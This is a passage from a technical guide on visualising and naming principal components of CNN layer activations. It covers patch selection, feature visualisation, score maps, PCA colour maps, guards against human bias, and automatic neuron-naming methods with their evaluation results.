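Two studies of single neurons suggest that this is a real danger. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's effect on the output is spread fairly evenly over all inputs, and that inputs producing lower activations often look very different from those producing the highest. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that a neuron's explanation changes with the range of activations considered, and that the lowest and highest ranges tend to get different categories of explanation. A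 component's score is a weighted sum of neuron activations, so there is little reason to expect it to be more uniform, though neither result is about principal components.

An easy remedy is to add random patches from across the range of scores, for example from around the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 99th percentiles. If the top patches show fur but those around the 90th percentile show sand and gravel, "fine irregular texture" describes the component better than "fur", which describes only the extreme.

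High contrast can also give a patch a top score, since it tends to raise many channels together. Dividing each score by the patch's distance from the mean, t/‖x − μ‖, corrects for this. The result is the cosine of the angle between the patch's deviation from the mean and the component v, so it favours patches that differ from the mean mainly along v. It is unreliable for patches close to the mean, whose tiny deviations can align with v by chance.

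### Patches near points along the component

For their 2025 study, Dey and colleagues used real patches in another way. They placed target points along the component,

p = μ + s v

with target scores s between the lowest and highest scores in the sample. For each point, they showed the patches whose activation vectors were closest to it. Their interactive demonstration has these pictures for AlexNet, for every residual block of the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and for ten layers of ViT-B/16, which is a transformer.

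The squared distance between a patch and a target point has two terms:

‖x − p‖² = (t − s)² + ‖r‖²

The first term penalises a patch for having the wrong score, and the second penalises it for differing from the average in any other way. Ranking by score ignores the second term completely. Suppose the target score is 10 and there are two candidate patches:

| Patch | Score | Squared off-component distance | Squared distance from the target |
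|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| B | 10 | 25 | 0 + 25 = 25 |

Ranking patches by score puts patch B first, but ranking them by distance puts patch A first because it is much closer to the target point. Patch A might show plain fur, and patch B a furry ear in front of a fence. Dey and colleagues chose distance because looking for the strongest activation makes it harder to isolate the effect of a single direction, and patch A isolates that effect better in this example.

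However, the method favours patches that are ordinary in every other respect, which may hide the situations in which the component usually matters. For example, if fur mostly appears on animals with eyes, ears and legs, a row of featureless fur swatches illustrates the direction clearly but poorly represents the patches that score highly.

The off-component term can outweigh the score. If a layer has a total variance of 100 and a component has a variance of 5, a target two standard deviations above the mean is at s = 4.47. A patch with exactly this score and a typical off-component part has a squared distance of 95 from the target. A bland patch with a score of zero and a squared off-component distance of 50 is closer, with a squared distance of 20 + 50 = 70. The picture for "two standard deviations up" would then show a patch with only an average score.

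This gets worse for later components. If the variance is 0.5 instead of 5, the squared distance from the mean to the target is only 2, and the same bland patches could appear in every picture along the row. Printing each patch's actual score beneath it reveals the problem. To avoid it, a researcher can first select the patches whose scores lie within 0.1 standard deviations of the target, then choose those with the smallest off-component distance. With a million normally distributed scores, about 900 patches would qualify even for a target three standard deviations from the mean.

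The spacing of the points also matters. In their 2020 work on the first layers of InceptionV1, Dey and colleagues compared two ways of placing points, although they illustrated each point with a synthetic image instead of real patches. Judging by eye, spacing the points evenly between the minimum and maximum gave more informative rows. The other method put an equal share of the data between neighbouring points, which placed too many points near zero, where most activations were.

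Even spacing also has a weakness, because the vectors with the lowest and highest scores determine the whole scale. Suppose one patch scores 40 and all the others score between −8 and 12. If the row has 32 evenly spaced points, as they used in 2020, 18 of them would fall between 12 and 40, where there are no patches. The pictures there would repeat the nearest patches. Running the row from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile avoids this, and the few patches beyond those limits can go in a separate group.

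Unlike two groups of extreme patches, an ordered row lets a viewer see whether anything changes steadily along it. Dey and colleagues tested this by asking volunteers to tell ordered rows from shuffled ones.

### Optimised images

Feature visualisation creates an image instead of searching for one. A program starts from random noise and computes how a small change to each pixel would affect some objective. It then changes the image slightly in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats these two steps thousands of times. The network's weights stay fixed.

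For a component, the simplest objective is the average score over the grid. If aᵢⱼ(I) is the activation vector that image I produces at position (i, j) of an h × w grid, the program looks for the image that maximises

(1/hw) Σᵢⱼ vᵀ(aᵢⱼ(I) − μ)

For the negative pole, it minimises the same quantity. Subtracting the mean only shifts the objective by a constant, so optimising it is equivalent to optimising a weighted sum of the individual channels' objectives, with the loadings as weights. *Feature Visualization* gives an encouraging two-channel example, in which adding a channel that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. But a conv3 component mixes up to 384 channels, and the article's pictures of random mixtures were hand-picked for being interpretable.

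Like the search for extreme patches, this objective puts no limit on the off-component distance. The image may also activate many other directions strongly, as long as the score rises. An alternative is to aim for a particular point p = μ + sv. In their 2020 paper, Dey and colleagues maximised the average cosine similarity between the target and the activation vectors:

(1/hw) Σᵢⱼ (p · aᵢⱼ(I)) / (‖p‖ ‖aᵢⱼ(I)‖)

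They also tried to reproduce the target at a single position, but found those pictures harder to interpret. Aiming for the same vector at every position tends to produce a repeating pattern, which suits textures but cannot show how a pattern fits into an object.

Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length and measures angles from zero, not from the mean. In the earlier two-channel example, the mean was (4, 4) and the first component was (1, 1)/√2. The points (2, 2) and (6, 6) score −2.83 and +2.83 on that component, but their cosine similarity is 1 because they lie on the same line through zero. The same image would therefore satisfy the objective for both, and a row of pictures along the component would show no change. The second component doesn't have this problem, because the cosine similarity between (6, 2) and (2, 6) is 0.6. In a real layer, the problem is worse the more closely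 a component's direction matches the mean's. Minimising the squared distance ‖aᵢⱼ(I) − p‖² solves it and also penalises off-component activity.

#### Keeping the noise out

Without further restrictions, the program produces high-frequency noise that strongly activates the network but means nothing to a person. According to *Feature Visualization*, the cause is not fully understood, but strided convolutions (those that move more than one pixel at a time) and pooling seem to be an important part of it. Both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

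One remedy is to describe the image by waves instead of pixels. The Fourier parameterisation writes the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the program adjusts the strength of each wave:

I = Σ_f (c_f / f) × wave_f

In photographs, the strength of a wave is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency f. Dividing c_f by f compensates for this, so typical values of c_f are about equally large across frequencies. It also makes fine detail develop more slowly during optimisation. In plain gradient descent, the factor 1/f applies once when the program computes the gradient for c_f and again when it converts c_f back into pixels, so a wave with ten times the frequency grows 100 times more slowly for the same pixel gradient. Olah and colleagues used the optimiser Adam, which evens out the step sizes, so the difference would be closer to tenfold. They also transformed the colours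 to remove the correlations between red, green and blue in the training images.

The parameterisation can represent any image, but it changes the path the optimisation takes and therefore which of many possible solutions it reaches. The difference is large in practice. When Dey and colleagues optimised pixels directly, the results resembled noise.

The other remedy is to transform the image slightly at random before every step and to optimise for the transformed version:

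maximise the average of objective(τ(I)) over random transformations τ

A noise pattern that depends on the exact alignment of pixels no longer activates the component when the image is shifted or rotated, but a patch of fur still does. For the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropped off the padding. They repeated this for 2,560 steps.

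These choices affect the final picture. Some methods suppress noise by blurring the image at each step, which also weakens real edges. This makes very fine stripes hard to draw, so the picture for a component that responds to them could show something else.

#### One image is not enough

A single optimised image shows only one way of reaching a high score. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from channel 143 of mixed4a, a middle layer of InceptionV1. The channel's picture looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images together, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. Real examples broadly confirmed this, including a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

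The added term compares the textures of the images. For each image, the program computes a table of how strongly every pair of channels is active together:

G_kl = Σᵢⱼ a_k(i, j) a_l(i, j)

It then subtracts the cosine similarities between the tables of different images from the objective. The same term works for a component, since it changes only how the images relate to one another. However, the term can introduce differences unrelated to the component. Olah and colleagues mention eyes as one such artefact, so an eye that appears in only one of four images is weak evidence that the component responds to eyes.

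### How informative synthetic images are

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such images help people predict what a channel of InceptionV1 responds to. Participants saw either synthetic or real reference images for the two extremes of a channel's activation, then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more strongly. The study covered channels from many layers, including the middle ones.

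The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with real photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. Real photographs were better in most layers. The difference was larger in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

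The study tested channels rather than principal components, and its design favoured good performance because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range. It therefore provides little evidence about patches with intermediate scores. Borowski and colleagues defend testing people on photographs after showing them other photographs, which may seem unfair, by arguing that the aim is usually to explain how a network behaves on natural images. Naming a component has the same aim.

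Their results support showing several pictures from both extremes. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% for real images and about 65% for synthetic ones. Adding more images or images from the opposite extreme improved performance, and three participants said the weakly activating images had been important for their decisions. The opposite extreme is even more relevant for a component, because its name has to describe a contrast.

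A more fundamental worry is that an optimised image can have a high score for reasons that never apply to a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks whose feature visualisations showed arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the networks behaved on photographs. This is possible because optimised images differ from photographs, so a network can process the two differently. Such networks would not arise by accident, but the team also found that ordinary networks process optimised images very differently from natural ones.

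A researcher can check for one version of this problem by running the finished image through the network and comparing its score and off-component distance with those of real patches. If real patches score at most 12 and the synthetic image scores 60, the image illustrates an activation far beyond any that the sampled photographs produce. Stopping the optimisation at a score of about 12 would make the picture more relevant, though perhaps less striking. Even then, the image may reach that score in an unrealistic way.

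#### Matching real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes the activations of the synthetic image resemble those of real reference images, instead of following the usual objective of making one activation as large as possible. For a channel in an inner layer, the references are the patches that activate it most.

The program compares the activations of each channel after sorting them by size. If z₍₁₎, …, z₍ₙ₎ are the sorted values for the synthetic image, and z′₍₁₎, …, z′₍ₙ₎ are those for the references, averaged at each rank, it minimises

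(1/n) Σₖ (z₍ₖ₎ − z′₍ₖ₎)²

over the channels of several layers. Sorting discards the positions, so an eye may appear anywhere in the picture, but an image with twenty eyes would have too many high values. This discourages the repeated patterns that are common in older feature visualisations.

If the reference patches for a fur channel also contained grass, the program would reproduce the grass. To prevent this, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target channel. They compute these estimates with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the channel's activation back through the network.

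In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures did better than those of MACO, a method that optimises only the positions of the waves and fixes their strengths at those of a typical image. For inner channels, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture matched real images that strongly activated the channel. VITAL received far more ratings of 4 and 5, but this task favours it because it uses such images to make its pictures. VITAL also did better on a harder task, in which people described a picture without hints, but those pictures were of output classes such as dog breeds, not of inner channels.

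The older methods did worse when Görgün and colleagues gave the synthetic class pictures back to the ResNet-50 that had guided their creation. The network assigned the intended class to only 21% of the pictures made with the Fourier parameterisation and 29% of those made with MACO, against 99.9% for VITAL. An image optimised for one output can evidently contain enough unrelated material to change the network's classification. This test does not directly assess pictures made for middle layers, where there is no classification to check.

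VITAL also works for directions that combine several channels, by starting the relevance calculation from the direction's weights. A researcher could presumably use a component's loadings as the weights and high-scoring patches as references. The synthetic image would be a readable summary of those patches, but weaker as an independent check on them, because any bias in how they were selected would carry over into the image.

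### Score maps

The methods so far produce pictures without showing where in a photograph the component is active. A score map adds this information. For each position (i, j) of one photograph, it shows

T(i, j) = vᵀ(xᵢⱼ − μ)

In conv3 this gives a grid of 13 × 13 scores, which a program enlarges to the size of the photograph and displays beside or over it. A colour scale with a neutral middle, such as blue through white to red, distinguishes the two poles. White then means an average score, not that the component is "off".

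Score maps are useful for catching wrong guesses about what a component responds to. If a researcher suspects that a component responds to fur, the map of a photograph of a dog on a carpet will show whether the carpet scores just as highly. The map also includes the positions with moderate scores, which a collection of extreme patches leaves out.

The maps look more precise than they are. Positions in conv3 are 16 pixels apart, so the smooth transitions between them come from the enlargement. Each score also depends on a receptive field up to 99 pixels wide. A bright spot on a dog's nose doesn't show that the nose caused the score, since the eyes may lie inside the same field. Each map covers only one photograph, and choosing photographs at random is safer than choosing those with the clearest maps.

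### Three components as colours

One image can show three components at once by using their scores as the amounts of red, green and blue. *Principal Feature Visualisation in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bakken, Kvam and colleagues, 2020) develops this into a method that needs only one pass through the network. The paper applies the method to the last convolutional layer of VGG16, so its results are about late features, but the calculation is the same for a middle layer.

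The method starts with a batch of images and treats the activation vector at every position of every image as one observation. After centring, it factorises the resulting matrix F, which has one row per position and one column per channel:

F = U S Vᵀ

In the singular value decomposition F = USVᵀ, the columns of V are the principal components and the columns of US are the scores, because FV = US. The paper describes the matrix with channels as rows, so it needs transposing for each column of US to contain one score per position. The first three columns of US, rearranged into grids and enlarged, become the red, green and blue of the picture.

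Bakken and colleagues multiply the picture by a brightness map before displaying it. To make this map, they add up all the channels at each position of the earlier layers, enlarge the results to the size of the image, and add them together. In their example, this weakened the colours in the background and strengthened those on the animals. But the result is no longer a map of scores. A region can be dark because its scores are close to zero or because the earlier layers had low activations there, and a viewer cannot tell which from the picture. It is better to leave out the brightness map when interpreting a component.

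When Bakken and colleagues ran the method on a batch of six photographs of dogs and cats, the three colours roughly separated dogs, cats and background. On single photographs, the colours marked parts such as ears and noses instead. The network was the same, but PCA found different directions because the images varied in different ways. They also ran the method on an untrained network, an informal version of the control described earlier, and got completely different pictures.

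Six images are also very few. With a 224 × 224 pixel input, the last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels, so six images give 1,176 strongly related vectors for fitting directions in a 512-dimensional space. The components describe those six photographs and may not reappear with six others, so a reading such as "red means dog" holds only for that batch.

To make colours comparable across photographs, the components can be fitted once on a large and varied sample, with the same mean, components and colour scale then applied to every photograph. Keeping the components but rescaling the colours for each image would not be enough. Suppose the first component runs from −2 to 8 in one photograph and from −5 to 5 in another. Stretching each range to fill 0 to 1 turns a score of zero, the sample average, into 0.2 in the first picture and 0.5 in the second, so identical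 patches get different amounts of red.

Even with a fixed scale, three colours are hard to read separately. Yellow means that the first two scores are both high, but brown is hard to trace back to particular scores. If a program stretches each component separately, a third component with a tenth of the first one's variance looks just as vivid. The picture also leaves out the fourth and later components. Three separate score maps are usually clearer, with the colour picture as an overview.

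#### What researchers have read into the colours

Bakken and colleagues used their pictures to predict a classifier's mistakes. They made a colour picture of five animal classes, with four images of each, using photographs from Pascal VOC2012, a dataset with 20 classes. Cats and dogs stood out, while cows, horses and sheep had similar colours, so they predicted that a classifier built on the same features would rarely confuse cats with dogs but would often confuse the other three with one another.

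They then retrained only the final layer of the network, and the prediction was partly right. The classifier labelled 11% of the sheep and 8.9% of the horses as cows. It labelled only 2.3% of the horses as sheep and 1.5% of the sheep as horses, both lower than the 5.5% of dogs it labelled as cats. The colours of 20 photographs had therefore matched a real similarity between cows and the two other species, but not one between horses and sheep.

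*TorchPRISM* (Szandała, 2021) presents a software tool that uses almost the same calculation, also with VGG16. The main difference is that the tool multiplies the scores by the channel sums of each layer, whereas Bakken and colleagues add the layers together first. It also clips the values to between −1 and 1 before converting them to colours. If many values are much larger than 1 in magnitude, clipping preserves little except their sign.

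In one example, Szandała compared three photographs of wolves with one of a coyote. He suggested, based on a patch of aquamarine on the mouth, that the mouth might be the main difference between the two animals for the network. Because there was only one coyote, the colour could equally reflect the angle of its head or the lighting. In another example, the picture did not separate the red marks on a black widow spider from the rest of its body, and he concluded that the model does not distinguish them. The picture can't support this conclusion because it shows only three components, and the marks could appear in a later one. He reports no quantitative tests of either interpretation.

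### Components of a chosen region

Sometimes the dependence on the data is useful. A component fitted to all of ImageNet may mostly separate sky from texture, while a researcher wants to know how the layer distinguishes one part of an animal's face from another. Jamzad, Srikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *P3CA*, let the user mark a region of the image, fit PCA to the vectors inside it, and apply the result to the whole image:

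z_p = W_Ωᵀ u_p for every position p

Here Ω is the marked region, and u_p is the vector at position p, centred and scaled using the region's mean and spread. The columns of W_Ω are the region's first three principal components, and z_p gives the three colour values. If the region is the whole image, this is ordinary PCA.

They tested the method on representations from image foundation models and on gene-expression measurements, not on the middle layers of a convolutional classifier. In a photograph of puppies, ordinary PCA separated the animals from the background but mixed up the parts of the face. Fitting PCA to a single region increased the variance of the three colour values there, by a factor of 8.4 for an ear, 11.3 for the muzzle and nose, and 13.6 for a larger part of the face.

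These factors are less impressive than they seem. By definition, a region's first three components capture the most variance that any three perpendicular directions can capture there, so an increase is almost guaranteed. The scaling also raises the variance. If every channel's variance inside the region were a tenth of its variance across the whole image, dividing by the region's own standard deviation would raise the variance tenfold even if the directions stayed the same.

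A test on colorectal tissue provides stronger evidence. Jamzad and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise tissue types from only the three colour values, then tested it on patients not included in the training data. With GigaPath, a foundation model for tissue images, balanced accuracy rose from 69% with ordinary PCA to 86% with components from a matching region for adenocarcinoma, and from 49% to 84% for smooth muscle. Components from the wrong region gave no comparable gain. The matching components therefore contained information that the first three ordinary components lacked, though a later ordinary component might have contained it too.

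In conv3, a single photograph would provide too little data for the method, since a region covering a dog's face might include only 20 of the 169 positions. Marking the same kind of region in several hundred photographs and pooling the vectors would give much more reliable directions. The resulting components would describe how dog faces differ from one another in conv3, and their names should mention dog faces, since the same direction may mean something else in a photograph of a car.

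## Naming a component from its pictures

A name such as "fur texture" is a hypothesis about what a component's score measures. A good name lets someone who has never seen the pictures guess whether a new patch will have a high, average or low score. To write one, a researcher has to look at more than the most striking patches.

### The procedure

A cautious way to name a component has four steps:

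1. Look at the real patches at both poles and at several steps between them.
2. Write down what changes along the row, as a change from one thing to another.
3. List at least two other properties that change along with it.
4. Record how confident the name is and over what range of scores it holds.

Take the earlier example of a component whose top patches show fur but whose moderately high ones show sand and gravel. Suppose its negative pole shows clear sky and painted walls, and the fur patches are browner than the sky and have more contrast. The record for this component might look like this:

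| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | From smooth surfaces to fine, irregular texture |
| Other properties that change | Contrast, brown colour, presence of an animal |
| Range | From 1 standard deviation below the mean to 3 above |
| Outside the range | Lower scores show a mixture of sky, walls and out-of-focus backgrounds |
| Confidence | Medium, because "contrast" fits almost all the pictures too |

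The list of other properties is easiest to write before the researcher settles on a name. It also provides the alternative interpretations for later tests.

A component's name should describe its whole row of pictures. In their 2020 work on the first layer of InceptionV1, Dey and colleagues found one row in which vertical edges became steadily finer and another in which dark-to-light edges turned into light-to-dark ones. They named these rows "frequency" and "phase". "Fine vertical edges" would have described only one end of the frequency row. Both rows came from independent component analysis, a relative of PCA whose directions need not be perpendicular, but the same advice applies to principal components.

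In a middle layer, naming what a patch looks like is also safer than naming the object it belongs to. The part of a patch that influences a conv3 vector is large enough to contain an eye but seldom a whole dog. "Dark round spot with a bright edge" is a clumsier name than "eye", but it also covers buttons and wheel hubs if those score highly too.

### Reading the negative pole

Dey and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the two ends of a principal component represent opposite concepts, while points near zero represent the mean activation vector. This interpretation works well for the first layers they studied, which have natural opposites such as orange and blue. It is less convincing in a middle layer, where a concept such as grass has no obvious opposite.

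Suppose a channel that responds to grass has a mean of 2 after the ReLU. On a lawn its value might be 6, or 4 above the mean. On a patch without grass its value is 0, or 2 below the mean. With a loading of 1, the channel then contributes −2 to the score, whether the patch shows sky, a brick wall or a face. If the component consisted of this channel alone, all patches without grass would tie for the lowest score. A researcher who happened to see nine patches of sky among them might name the component "sky versus grass", although the score depends only on the response to grass.

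Real components mix many channels, so absence and presence can both lower the score. Suppose there is also a fur channel with a mean of 1, and the component is 0.8 × grass − 0.6 × fur:

| Patch | Grass channel | Fur channel | Grass contribution | Fur contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 6 | 0 | +3.2 | +0.6 | +3.8 |
| Dog on a lawn | 3.5 | 3 | +1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | −1.6 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
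| Dog's fur | 0 | 3 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −2.8 |

Fur has the lowest score, so "grass versus fur" is a fair name here, but more than half of the fur patch's negative score comes from the missing grass. A patch can also have a score of zero without being average. The dog on a lawn in the table has a score of zero because two strong activations cancel out. Among patches with a score of zero, only one with no off-component part equals the mean.

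A simple calculation can help to separate absence from presence. The score is vᵀx − vᵀμ, so a patch on which every channel is silent has the score

t₀ = −vᵀμ

In the example, t₀ is −1.0, the score of the sky. No channel is negative after the ReLU, so a patch can score below t₀ only if at least one channel with a negative loading is active. Patches below t₀ therefore contain something that lowers the score, while those between t₀ and zero may just lack whatever raises it. If t₀ is positive, the researcher should reverse the component's sign before applying this rule. Splitting the scores of the lowest patches into contributions, as in the table, shows which channels lower them.

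Before the ReLU, a channel's activation can fall far below zero, and the patches with the lowest activations may show something that suppresses the channel. For the InceptionV1 channel that wheels activate and eyes suppress, "wheels versus eyes" would be a reasonable name before the ReLU but not after it.

A channel can also have a high activation because a concept is missing. *What is Missing?* (2026) explains how this can happen in a ReLU network. The channel needs a negative connection from whatever detects the concept, and something else to activate it, such as a positive constant. With a constant of 3 and a weight of −1 on the grass channel, the output is ReLU(3 − 6) = 0 on the lawn and 3 on patches without grass. A component with a large positive loading on such a channel could have a positive pole full of unrelated patches. When the patches at a pole seem to have nothing in common,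 it can help to check whether they all lack something found at the other pole.

A low end can still have a meaningful name. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, described both ends of the response range for neurons in the macaque visual cortex, in the early area V1 and the mid-level area V4. They used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict each neuron's responses, to find the 15 most and 15 least activating images among 1.2 million. A language model compared captions of these images and described what activated and what suppressed the neuron. An image generator then made new pictures from the descriptions.

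The digital twin predicted that pictures of the suppressing features would bring 97.6% of the V4 neurons below the 5th percentile of their responses to natural images. In V1 the figure was 56%, although descriptions of the activating features worked about as well as in V4. Lad and colleagues suggest that there may be no words for the simple patterns that suppress V1 neurons. These percentages describe predicted responses of biological neurons and do not carry over to conv3, but they suggest that a low end can have its own content, and that this content may be harder to put into words.

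### Why the top pictures mislead

The highest-scoring patches are the easiest to name, but they account for little of what a unit does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng zeroed the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the effect on every ImageNet validation image. For each image, they averaged the change in accuracy and the change in loss, each as a share of the network's total. They then ranked the images by the channel's average activation and calculated what share of its total absolute effect came from the top-ranked images.

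ResNet-50 has four main groups of layers, layer1 to layer4. The results for the last three were:

| Images included | Layer2 | Layer3 | Layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.57% | 1.37% | 2.01% |
| Top 10% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 62.1% | 76.9% | 84.6% |

Highly activating images matter more than average ones. The top 15 have about four times their proportional share of the effect in layer2 and about eleven times in layer4. But naming a component from 15 images leaves more than 99% of the effect unexamined, and this problem is worse in the middle of the network than at the end.

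The measure may exaggerate how widely the effect is spread. It sums absolute values, so thousands of tiny and perhaps unsystematic changes can produce a large total. The ranking also uses the average activation over the grid, so an image with one small but strongly activating detail may not rank near the top. This could explain part of the difference between middle and late layers.

The result is for neurons, but a similar argument applies to principal components. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and removing a component affects each patch in proportion to the size of its score. The top 10% of patches would then account for 22% of the total effect, the bottom 10% for another 22%, and the middle 80% for the remaining 56%. The top 0.03% would account for about 0.14%. Real scores have heavier tails, so the extremes would matter more, but the middle would probably still matter.

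Images with mid-range scores can also show something different from those at the top. Oikarinen and Weng describe neuron 136 in layer4, which activates most strongly on snow and skiing and less strongly on dog-like animals. A researcher who looked only at the top images would name it "snow". An accurate record of a component with this pattern would give two names with separate score ranges, or restrict "snow" to the highest scores.

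### Confirmation bias

People are more likely to notice a change they already expect, as Dey and colleagues warned in 2020. Their own study was open to this problem because they looked for seven expected attributes among the 16 components of each layer. With PCA, they found five in the first layer and six in the second.

Searching many rows for the same attribute makes false matches likely. If an observer has a 10% chance of seeing a given attribute in a row where it doesn't change, the chance of seeing it at least once in 16 such rows is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The expected attributes came from earlier research on the same network, so most of the matches may well be correct, but finding a match is weak evidence on its own.

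The most useful remedy is to have several people name the components independently, in writing, before discussing them. At two minutes per component, four people would need about eight and a half hours in total to name 64 components. Someone who doesn't know which names were given to the same component can then judge whether they mean the same thing. If one person writes "fur", another "gravel" and a third "high contrast", the component doesn't yet have a name. People can also agree on a wrong name because they share habits. For example, all four may notice the animals in a row of pictures and overlook the contrast.

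The people naming the components should not see the component numbers or explained variances. Someone who knows that a row shows the first component of conv3 will expect it to show something important. Rows should appear in random order, with the poles swapped at random. Mixing in rows for random directions in the activation space also helps. If people confidently name 70% of the components and 50% of the random directions, a name is only weak evidence that a component is meaningful.

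Publishing every picture lets readers look for alternative names. Dey and colleagues included the rows they interpreted in the appendix of their 2020 paper and put the results in an interactive demonstration. In the paper itself, they printed only 6 of the 32 pictures in each row, and for the main example they chose the 6 most informative. This selection makes the figure easier to read, but it can make a name look more convincing than the full row would. The full row should be available for every component, including those without a name.

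Finally, researchers should be able to leave a component unnamed, and they should report how often they did so. Dey and colleagues did not name the directions they found with two other methods, non-negative matrix factorisation and locally linear embedding. The factorisation pictures hardly changed along the row, and the embedding pictures changed without any apparent pattern.

The shuffling test that Dey and colleagues later gave to 22 people is a useful check before naming a component. If people can't distinguish the ordered row from a shuffled copy, there is probably no steady change to name. Passing the test doesn't validate a particular name, because people can see that a row changes smoothly without knowing whether the important change is in texture, colour or contrast.

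### Automatic naming

Conv3 has 384 components and therefore 768 poles, which is a lot to name by hand. Many of the automatic systems for naming single neurons could also name components. They need only one activation per image or a map of activations across it, and a component's scores can replace either. Running a system once on the scores and once on the scores with their signs reversed would name each pole.

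#### Matching to labelled images

Network Dissection uses Broden, a collection of images in which every pixel has labels. For each channel, it selects the 0.5% of positions with the highest activations and compares this region T with the region L that has a particular label:

IoU = area of (T and L) / area of (T or L)

The label with the highest value becomes the name if it passes a threshold. In 2020, Dey and colleagues proposed using Broden for tuning dimensions, but left this for future work.

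The method works poorly for very common concepts. If grass covers 15% of the labelled area and the selected 0.5% of positions all lie on grass, the IoU is 0.5/15, or 3.3%, so a perfect grass detector would fail the 4% threshold mentioned earlier. The 0.5% cut-off also means that the name describes only the positions with extreme scores, and the method can't produce a name that is missing from the labels.

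INVERT, a later system, needs only labels for whole images. It searches for the label, or logical combination of labels, that best separates high activations from low ones. Labelling whole images takes less work than labelling pixels, but labels such as "dog" suit components in late layers better than a conv3 component that responds to fine texture.

#### Using vision-language models

Systems based on CLIP do not need hand-labelled images. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, so it can estimate how well any word fits any image. CLIP-Dissect uses these estimates to find the word that best fits a neuron's most activating images.

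Oikarinen and Weng's method, also called Linear Explanations, tries to fit the whole range of activations instead. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, so its prediction for image x is

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

Here P(c | x) is the estimated probability that concept c appears in image x, taken either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The weighted sum for neuron 136 begins with weights of 2.78 for "snowmobile", 2.60 for "ski" and 1.97 for "sled". A weighted sum seems well suited to a component, because a component's score is also continuous.

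Other systems write free-form descriptions. MILAN uses a captioning model trained on human descriptions of neurons. Describe-and-Dissect captions crops from the most activating images and uses a language model to summarise the captions. MAIA gives a language model tools for running its own experiments, such as editing an image and measuring how the activation changes.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) names a neuron by repeated guessing. It starts with a list of ImageNet classes and the neuron's average activation for pictures of each. A language model uses the list to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation for those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the system tries a more general name, then chooses the highest-scoring concept. For one neuron, it moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell"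 to "weightlifting".

On average, the final name came from the language model for 25% of neurons and from the initial vocabulary for the rest. ImageNet classes are a questionable starting vocabulary for a middle layer. For conv3, it would make sense to start with words for textures, colours and simple shapes.

The systems also differ in whether they use crops or whole photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that crops lead Describe-and-Dissect to vague names such as "various perched creatures", and they doubt that cropping is useful even in lower layers. However, Describe-and-Dissect's names correlated better with the activations than theirs did on both networks trained to recognise places. Crops are also hard to avoid for conv3, since a model given the whole photograph may output "dog" because of a head outside the receptive field.

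#### How often the names hold up

The best direct evidence on middle layers comes from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. Oikarinen and Weng used a second SigLIP model to predict a neuron's activation on new images from its name alone. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 would be a perfect match. The averages for ResNet-50 were:

| Method | Layer1 | Layer2 | Layer3 | Layer4 |
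|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| MILAN | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Linear Explanations with SigLIP | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Even the best method did poorly in the middle layers. A correlation of 0.22 corresponds to about 5% of the variance, even with descriptions that used three or four concepts instead of one. The test is somewhat unfair to earlier layers, because SigLIP scored whole images and couldn't predict where in the image a neuron would be active. It also favoured Linear Explanations, which used a related model to write the names. When a CLIP model replaced SigLIP, Linear Explanations' result for layer4 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, though the method still did best.

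A study with human judges found similarly weak matches in late layers. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested five systems on 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. People marked which images contained the named concept, and the researchers calculated how well these answers correlated with the neuron's activations. Each system could use only one concept per neuron.

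Linear Explanations had an average correlation of 0.19 and CLIP-Dissect 0.16, while MAIA, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect were close to 0.12. The two systems that rely on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these two systems focus on the highest activations and so write names that are too specific, and that the quality of their names varies more from neuron to neuron.

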